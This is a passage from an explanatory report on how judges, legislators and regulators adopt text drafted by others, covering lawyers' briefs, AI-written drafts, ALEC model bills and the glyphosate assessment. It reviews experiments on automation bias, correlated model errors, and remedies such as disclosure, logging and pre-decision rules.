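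The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model; newer models are better. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages in the file that support its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students to review these cases and gave the assistant to a random subset of them. The table shows how often each requirement was judged correctly.

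| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
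| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time for each requirement by 26 percent. Students with the assistant usually did slightly better than the assistant alone, which suggests they weren't simply accepting its answers, but this difference could be due to chance.

Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. But students with the assistant also made a few mistakes, across the requirements, that students working alone avoided. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check other sources. In this study, the assistant's correct recommendations helped more than its wrong ones hurt.

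The links to the file may explain why the students caught so many mistakes. The trial can't confirm this, because no group got recommendations without links. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, and busy court staff might click on fewer links. These requirements also mostly have definite answers. A judge can check a payment date against one page of the file, but can't check whether an argument is sound that way.

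### Speed, quality and invented material

Trials with law students consistently find that AI saves time, but its effect on quality has changed as models have improved. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

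*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent, a legal product that bases its answers on documents it retrieves. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing a legal memo. They did two with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI.

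This time the quality of the work rose too. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38 to 140 percent on five of the six tasks. Students who used Vincent submitted about as much invented material as students without AI. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but it contained new inventions. A reader who takes depth as a sign of reliability could trust the riskier document more. Both tools are now old, so the trial is better evidence of the danger of judging reliability by depth than of how often current models invent things.

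AI can also save time without writing any analysis. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI-written summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut working time by about 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the Brazilian pilot study *AI and Judicial Productivity*, court clerks produced about ten more case files a day with software that groups similar court documents. Tools that highlight or group documents leave the original text in front of the reader, so they may avoid some risks of ready-made analysis.

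### When the advice is a number

Some American judges have used risk scores for years. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, and the judge considers the score when setting bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds little sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the program's recommendation 70 percent of the time. Judges often reach the same decision without a score, so not all of that agreement is necessarily deference, and the scores made no significant difference to how often judges misjudged a defendant's risk. In Virginia, a similar tool had less influence on sentences over time.

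Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants a prediction, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. But the Netherlands had just had a scandal over an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud, which may have made the participants unusually wary.

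These results are reassuring about scores but may not apply to drafts. A draft includes the explanation a judge would otherwise have to write, so rejecting it means more work. Rejecting a risk score usually doesn't, because the judge has to explain the decision either way. *Man and machine* also cites a 1975 study in which judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. Judges may find a risk score easier to ignore than a recommendation from a lawyer they see every day.

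### The same advice under different names

No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges treat the same text differently when they think a lawyer, a clerk or a model wrote it. Such a test would help in comparing AI with briefs. The closest experiment used numbers instead of text.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law or policing, about 29 of whom had been judges. Participants read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could change their own. The researchers varied only the stated source of the second estimate, which was an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves.

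They measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first says 40 percent, sees advice of 60 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved half the distance to the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Most answers gave the advice less weight than that, so people trusted their own estimates most. Among the sources of advice, they gave the algorithm about 6 percent more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12 percent more than the survey.

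People's stated views of algorithms were a poor guide to how they used them. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors", then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which judges say they are skeptical of AI.

In another of their experiments, participants sentenced a man who had pleaded guilty to a cocaine offense. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two. Participants gave sentences closer to two years when the adviser was a prosecutor or probation officer than when it was a judge or an algorithm. The researchers suggest that prosecutors are persuasive when they recommend a light sentence because they usually want heavy ones. Judges can read briefs the same way, discounting claims that help the lawyer's client but trusting concessions that hurt the client. They can't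 do this with an AI model's analysis unless they know which side the model tends to favor.

These experiments took place in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and included too few judges to analyze separately. The algorithm's label mentioned "thousands of past defendant records", which may have made it sound more authoritative than the others.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments, each with about 1,730 Japanese adults who acted as jurors in a murder case. Some read that the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence, and others read the reverse. Swapping the recommendations made no difference to the sentences participants chose, even when the defendant had killed an abusive husband, a case in which the researchers had expected people to prefer a human's view.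 Participants saw only the recommendations, without any reasons for them.

People do object to machines making decisions. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people see rulings by machines as less fair than rulings by human judges. But people who dislike AI judges may still give a model's advice as much weight as an expert's.

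### When the draft has an opinion

A model's draft can also change what its user believes. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that leaned toward one answer. Their texts shifted toward that answer, and so did their views in a survey afterward. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which reviews this line of work, reports that paragraph-length AI suggestions influence opinions more than shorter ones.

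Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions influence writers by interviewing 19 people who had written with AI and tracing how ideas developed in 1,291 writing sessions. Much of the writers' work became reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less room for their own ideas. They didn't notice the influence, and felt in control because they could always edit the text. A judge who edits a clerk's or a model's draft could also feel in control and not notice how the draft influenced the decision.

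People often make few changes to AI-written text that is meant to express their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults considered three political proposals each. For each proposal, they rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which participants had to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were slight. The median edited version scored 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means no change.

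The editing rate stayed below 30 percent even when the model was given only the person's rating and had to guess the reasons for it. Most people left the model's reasons unchanged, although they had just written down their own. A judge who tells a model only which side has won puts it in much the same position.

The study shows how readily people will put their name to reasons they didn't supply. It doesn't show that the paragraphs changed anyone's mind, since survey participants have much less at stake than judges and many may have genuinely agreed with the model's reasons.

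### Whether to decide before reading the draft

Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who drafts with AI, decides who wins before he asks for a draft. No experiment seems to have tested this practice with judges. The British participants had stated their opinions before they saw the model's text, and their results suggest that deciding first may protect a judge's decision from the AI's influence better than it protects the judge's reasons.

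The closest legal evidence comes from a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes the trial, which Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues ran with about 100 law students. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the students first wrote a memo on unfamiliar legal materials, some with AI, then took a closed-book test, applied the law to new facts and revised their answer.

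The students who started with AI did no worse on the test, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. This suggests that reading AI-written analysis first didn't weaken their understanding. They also did better later, even after the researchers took the AI away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers. Schwarcz thinks the AI helped them understand the legal framework.

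This counts against the view that people must write their own first analysis to understand a problem. But these students used AI to organize a body of law rather than reading a draft that argued for one side, and they were tested on their understanding soon afterward. A judge who starts with a one-sided draft might understand the law just as well and still overlook the other side's best point.

A study design from medicine could be used to test whether judges rely less on an AI draft when they decide before reading it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimate the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample, then see an AI estimate and give a final answer. The researchers count automation bias when a pathologist changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In a similar test, one group of judges would write down a result and their main reasons, then read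 a faulty draft and issue a ruling. A second group would read the same draft before deciding anything. If the second group adopted the draft's result more often, that would support Rodriguez's rule. But if both groups adopted its faulty reasons equally often, deciding first would not be enough.

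## How far the comparison with AI holds

Nobody seems to have run such a test on judges, so any forecast of how they will treat a model's draft still depends partly on how they treat briefs. The comparison explains fairly well why judges copy, since a finished text saves work whoever wrote it. It is less useful for predicting what happens after they copy, because the losing side can answer a brief and anyone can compare it with the opinion years later, while a model's draft usually never leaves the judge's chambers.

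### The predictors applied to model text

In this table, "direct" means researchers observed people using AI, though few of those people were judges. "Analogy" means the prediction comes only from studies of human-written text.

| Predictor of copying | Likely effect on adoption of model text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source | Raises it | Partly direct: advice given as numbers, and laypeople's trust in links |
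| Clear prose | Raises it, whether or not the text is correct | Direct for explanations, from laypeople; mixed for readability |
| Repetition | Probably raises it | Analogy |
| Agreement with the reader | Raises it, probably more than for briefs | Partly direct: some judges ask for text to fit a conclusion |
| Routine cases | Raises it | Analogy |
| Short staffing | Raises it | Analogy |

The Solicitor General's office has earned the justices' trust over many cases. A judge who uses one model every day may come to trust it too, but on weaker evidence, because an unnoticed mistake looks like a success. General suspicion of machines probably won't offset that trust. In experiments by Kennedy and colleagues, people gave an algorithm's estimate slightly more weight than a judge's.

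The evidence on clear explanations is more direct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Some of its responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer.

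| Response included | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and a draft opinion is almost entirely explanation. Links helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked one, and some wrote that links made an answer more credible just by being there. People accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it didn't. A model that writes more consistently would remove one of the few warnings that readers notice.

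*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found, however, that neither the length nor the readability of an AI's answers predicted how much they persuaded people. This may be because nearly all such answers are easy to read. Good writing in a brief is at least a weak sign of a careful lawyer, but a model writes smoothly whether or not it has the law right, so judges can't infer care from its fluency.

Repetition could become a bigger problem with AI. If both lawyers and the judge's clerk consult models, the same argument can reach the judge three times, seemingly from three different authors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar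 errors. Judges may find an argument more convincing after several models repeat it, but this is still a guess based on research on people and briefs.

Political agreement hardly affected how much the justices copied from briefs, but a brief's position is fixed before the judge reads it, whereas a judge who dislikes a model's draft can ask for another. Some of the Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT for text to fit a conclusion they had apparently already reached. Models also adapt to users without being told to. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that their responses tend to mirror the rhetorical and lexical quality of the user's prompt, though this doesn't show that they adopt the user's views. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that GPT-5 with reasoning gives relatively stable answers when questions about the meaning of legal language are reworded. This makes accidental steering less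 likely, but a judge can still steer the model deliberately, for example by asking for an opinion in the landlord's favor. A judge who did so would adopt more of the model's text, but the text would have less influence on the result.

The prediction that judges will adopt more AI text in routine cases and understaffed courts rests on the effort that copying saves. Courts already accept routine paperwork readily. Worledge and colleagues found that Los Angeles court staff, working without AI, had granted all 92 default judgment requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented any judgment. An AI draft with citations to the file would probably face no closer scrutiny, but nobody has compared how much AI text judges adopt in routine and difficult cases, or in well-staffed and understaffed courts.

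### A draft without an opponent

Judges can discount a brief because they know what the client wants. A model has no client, so the most obvious source of slant is gone, but it can still have undisclosed leanings. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. A judge who knew about this leaning could correct for it, but would have to learn the leanings of each new model. Whoever writes the prompt can also introduce the same slant as a client would, by asking the model to defend one result.

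The lack of an opponent matters more. A judge normally asks for a model's draft privately, and the losing side can't respond to it. Both features troubled the Supreme Court in *Jefferson v. Upton*. But a law clerk's memo shares them and courts accept it, so privacy alone can't be the objection. Unlike a model, a clerk can explain why a case is missing from the memo and usually remembers what else was in the file. The judge also chose the clerk and can dismiss him.

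Another difference is that briefs survive, which let Feldman measure copying, while a conversation with a chatbot may exist only in an account that nobody else can open. A court can also punish a lawyer, as the Georgia appeals court did in *Shahid*, but when a model used in chambers invents a case, only the judge and the staff can be held responsible.

A model can argue both sides of a case equally hard, which a party's lawyer won't do. In the lease dispute, a judge could ask for the best ruling for the tenant and the best for the landlord, and have both within minutes. That would be especially useful when one side hasn't appeared. But the absent tenant may have a receipt that isn't in the file, and neither draft could take it into account. If the model leaves a precedent out of one draft, it may well leave it out of the other.

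Having a different company's model check the draft helps less than one might hope. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

### One mistake in 200 cases

A model that misreads a statute can mislead every judge who asks, whereas a lawyer's misreading usually misleads one judge at a time. Suppose 200 tenants in one state have given notice by text message, and each case depends on whether that counts as "in writing". Assume the law has a correct answer, judges adopt whatever draft they get, and any draft has a 4 percent chance of being wrong.

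If 200 different people write the drafts and err independently, the average number of wrong rulings is 200 × 0.04 = 8. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, so there will usually be between 5 and 11 wrong rulings.

Now suppose that one model writes all 200 drafts and gives the same answer every time, with a 96 percent chance of being right in every case and a 4 percent chance of being wrong in every case. The average number of wrong drafts is still 8, but the actual number is either 0 or 200, and the standard deviation is 200 × √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 39.

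If opponents catch three of every four errors, the average number of wrong rulings falls from 8 to 2, whether the briefs come from separate authors or one model. With separate authors, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4. With one model, there will usually be no wrong rulings, but if the model is wrong, about 50 of the 200 rulings will still be wrong after opponents object. The third row below assumes that an opponent appears in only 6 percent of cases, the rate at which people respond to debt suits in Los Angeles.

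| Opponents | Average wrong rulings | Separate authors: standard deviation | One model: possible results | One model: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.8 | 0 or 200 | 39 |
| In every case | 2 | 1.4 | 0 or about 50 | 10 |
| In 6% of cases | 7.6 | 2.7 | 0 or about 191 | 37 |

The assumption that a model errs on all cases or none is too strong. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested leading models of the time on 500 questions drawn from real cases. The models sometimes picked a different winner when asked exactly the same question again. This instability makes a single answer less reliable, but it also makes a model less likely to repeat the same error in every case.

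Even partial correlation is enough to cause trouble. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96 × (1 + 199ρ)). A correlation of only 0.1 makes it about 13, more than four times the figure for independent authors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions, so ten agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A correlation of 0.68 in the lease cases would give a standard deviation of about 32. Using several companies' models might not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

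These correlations may overstate what models share. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models can fail together because a question is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a mistake that all the models shared would make the question look hard. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

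The cause makes little difference to the tenants, who lose together either way. But it matters for the comparison with human authors, because many lawyers and judges will get a hard question wrong too. Human errors are also linked because lawyers copy from the same successful briefs, and a mistaken appeals court ruling can bind every trial judge below it. The true figure for separate authors is therefore above 2.8, though probably far below 39.

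The equal error rates also matter. If the model were wrong 2 percent of the time instead of 4, it would halve the average number of wrong rulings, and a court might reasonably accept the risk of a large failure for that. Each judge may be right to choose the most accurate model while the courts as a whole do worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare compared with noisier, independent evaluators. Nobody knows what error rates to use in such a comparison. In Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, the law professor Daniel Ho says that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform.

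Uniformity has benefits too. Tenants with identical leases should get identical rulings, and human judges often fail to give them. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, although courts had assigned the cases at random.

A shared mistake is also easier to correct once someone finds it. Suppose the 200 cases come up one after another, and the first successful objection leads every later judge to fix the draft. If an opponent appears in every case, courts will issue on average a third of a wrong ruling before the first successful objection. If opponents appear in 6 percent of cases, the average is about 21. But later judges can fix the draft only if they hear about the objection. A trial judge who corrects one tenant's case has no routine way to warn colleagues who used the same model, and may not know that they did.

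### Legislators and model bills

State legislators also get finished text from outsiders. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that companies largely fund, drafts model bills and offers them to legislators. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, identified the legislators in ten states who had introduced or sponsored ALEC bills in 1995. By his estimates, those with no leadership role on a committee relied on ALEC for about 17 percent of their bills, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more such roles. Committee leaders have more staff and usually know their subject better, so this measure can't separate the effect of staff help from that of experience.

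*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared the wording of nearly 400 state bills on 12 policies. It scored each bill from 0 to 100 by its cosine similarity to the most similar bill that another state had already passed. Legislatures with longer sessions, better pay and more staff copied less. The statistical model predicts a score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. Spending on staff seemed the most likely reason, but its effect was not statistically significant in a version of the model with weaker assumptions. Scores were about nine points higher when an interest group had circulated a model bill.

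The evidence from legislators supports the idea that officials copy when they lack time and help. It is stronger than the evidence from judges, since studies of judges found no clear effect of workload or clerks. But politics matters more for legislators than for judges. Hertel-Fernandez estimates that the most conservative legislators relied on ALEC for 35 percent of their bills if they had no committee leadership role and 10 percent if they had at least three. Among the most liberal, leadership made no clear difference. Shortage of staff seems to have led legislators to copy from people they already agreed with.

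One reason may be that legislators choose whose drafts to read, while judges receive briefs from both sides. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate whom Hertel-Fernandez quotes, said that even progressive colleagues had introduced ALEC bills after hearing only one side, and that it was "easy to get caught and not realize what you're doing". A judge who asks a model for a draft also chooses what to ask for. In that respect, legislators' use of outside drafts may be a better guide to how judges will use AI than judges' own use of briefs.

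Legislators who copy a bill also copy its mistakes. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that cited the wrong federal statute because legislators had copied the error from an ALEC model. The governor noticed the error and vetoed the bill. Copying can also mean that states learn less from each other. Researchers writing for LSE (2015) found that on two issues, legislators had drawn on interest groups' model bills instead of other states' experience. In Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Jansa said that copying was associated with about a 12 percent reduction in a policy's success, based on data such as organ donor registrations. However, states with small staffs may also be worse at carrying out their laws, which could explain some of that reduction.

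### The glyphosate assessment

A German case from pesticide regulation looks more like a judge adopting one side's findings. Companies that want the European Union to renew its approval of a pesticide must submit studies and summarize them, and officials from one member state write the first assessment. For the weedkiller glyphosate, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health risks. It concluded in 2015 that glyphosate does not cause cancer, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable human carcinogen.

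In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used WCopyfind to compare the assessment with the companies' application. Members of the European Parliament had commissioned the report, and Burtscher-Schaden works for an environmental group, but the documents and data are public. In the chapters on published research, 72.8 percent of the text came from the application. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden classified 50.1 percent of the text as plagiarism because the agency presented it as its own assessment. The copied text included all 58 ratings of how reliable the published studies were, as well as the passage explaining how the agency had reviewed this research.

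The share was higher, at 81.4 percent, in the chapters on the companies' own unpublished studies. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden did not call this plagiarism, because the agency had announced that it was reproducing the companies' summaries and had added its own comments. BfR's *Glyphosate* (2017) explains that the agency set these comments in italics so readers could see where it disagreed.

BfR's defense resembles that of judges who sign a lawyer's draft. Its *Glyphosate assessment* (2017) describes reusing an applicant's text after critical review as standard practice worldwide, and says there is no reason to rewrite correct statements. The agency said it had deleted many passages that were wrong or unsound. It also said its conclusion about cancer relied mainly on a later addendum, and that regulators in several other countries had agreed with the conclusion. In 2019 it rejected "all accusations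 of deliberate deception", according to Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019).

The agency may well have been right about glyphosate, and an overlap score can't show otherwise. But when the German Environment Agency reviewed the published research on environmental risks in the same application, it copied only 2.5 percent of its text, so the procedure didn't require officials to adopt the companies' wording. The two agencies covered different research and may have had different amounts of time, so the gap doesn't show why one copied so much more than the other. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden also cite a Bavarian broadcaster that found unattributed copying in 15 of 25 other European pesticide assessments.

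Judges are not unusual in adopting outsiders' text, and officials can do so even when they have the skill and expertise to write their own. The health agency, for example, had toxicologists who could have written every page.

### Remedies and what they would cost

The simplest remedy is for judges to disclose their use of AI. Printing the whole exchange, as the Colombian judge did, lets a higher court check what the chatbot contributed. A general notice is much less useful. The glyphosate assessment, for example, explained the officials' method in a passage that was itself copied. Judges also have a reason to stay silent, because people regard machine rulings as less fair and a losing party could use the disclosure to attack a sound decision. This is a serious objection to saying only that "AI assisted" with a ruling, since that gives the loser a grievance and no way to test it. Naming the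 passages that a model drafted would be fairer to everyone.

Courts could also keep the prompts and drafts, much as Brazil's systems are supposed to keep a log of use. A log would help most after something has gone wrong, when an appeals court may otherwise have only the judge's own account, as in the Mississippi case. But deliberation is secret for good reasons. A judge who types "what is wrong with the tenant's argument?" may only be testing an idea, and would stop asking if the tenant's lawyer could read the question. Judges who feared exposure might switch to private accounts that courts don't log. Courts could avoid much of this by sealing the log and letting only a reviewing court open it, and only when a party points to a specific sign of trouble. Logs cost little to store, but they can't show whether the judge read the draft.

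A rule that judges must decide a case before a model drafts the opinion takes almost no effort to follow, and it keeps the draft from determining the winner by accident. *Man and machine* cites research showing that judges are prone to anchoring, in which the first figure or suggestion they see pulls their judgment toward it. But it also cites research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A fluent draft could strengthen that tendency in a judge who has already picked a winner. Nobody can check when the judge decided. The rule would be more useful if judges first wrote a page giving their main reasons and their answer to the loser's best point, much as the trial judge in *Anderson* did.

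A judge could also have the model draft a ruling for each side. Comparing the two should make omissions easier to notice, as it does with two lawyers' drafts. But if Llewellyn was right that a competent lawyer can make a perfect case for either side, a good model can too, and the judge won't be able to tell from two polished drafts which one is right. Both drafts may also omit the same point and still look balanced. When both parties have lawyers, the judge already has two adversarial accounts, and rereading the losing brief is probably a better use of the time. Paired drafts are much easier to justify when only one side has appeared.

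The evidence best supports showing the parties a draft before it becomes final. In the two withdrawn American rulings, the losing side found errors that the judges' chambers had missed. In the chapters on published glyphosate research, officials added most of their own text only after a public consultation. In the lease example, opponents who catch three-quarters of the errors prevent three-quarters of the wrong rulings.

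The main drawback is delay. Every case would get another round of argument, and losing parties would use it to reargue the whole dispute as well as to correct mistakes. The draft would also reveal the judge's thinking before it was settled, which might make judges less willing to change their minds. The people most exposed to unchecked text are often those who never respond. A court could limit the step to contested cases in which a model wrote a substantial part of the reasoning, and give the parties a few days to point out only factual and citation errors. It would need some other check for uncontested cases.

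Routine audits could show which judges adopt everything they receive. A court could run WCopyfind on a random sample of rulings and briefs at little expense and produce a count like the one in Harris County. But a model can reword a brief in seconds and bring its overlap score close to zero, so punishing high scores would mostly teach judges to paraphrase. Legislators have long reworded borrowed material by hand. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ALEC's ideas home to "disguise them a little bit".

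It would be better to audit whether rulings are correct. For the Los Angeles audit, three law students independently checked each of 188 cases at about 14 minutes a case, or roughly 130 hours in total. That was enough to find many cases with defects the court had missed. But routine debt suits have a checklist, and auditing legal argument would require experienced lawyers, who may disagree with each other. Auditors would also have to leave judges free to decide unpopular cases without fearing a bad score.

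Finally, appeals courts could defer less to text that a judge adopted from someone else. The Harris County files are the best argument for this, though Mississippi has abandoned a similar rule. Critics of such rules argue, with good reason, that appeals judges did not see the witnesses and may be no better placed to find the facts. Closer review would also mean more appeals, and it would reward judges who hide their sources. For state prisoners in federal court, Congress would have to change the 1996 law.

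English and Canadian courts avoid some of these problems by asking whether the judgment deals with the losing side's main arguments. Cosmetic edits can't meet that test. A model can write a plausible answer to those arguments, so the test would catch fewer careless judges than it once did. But even a model-written answer gives the losing side something specific to dispute on appeal, which the one-sided findings in Harris County often did not.
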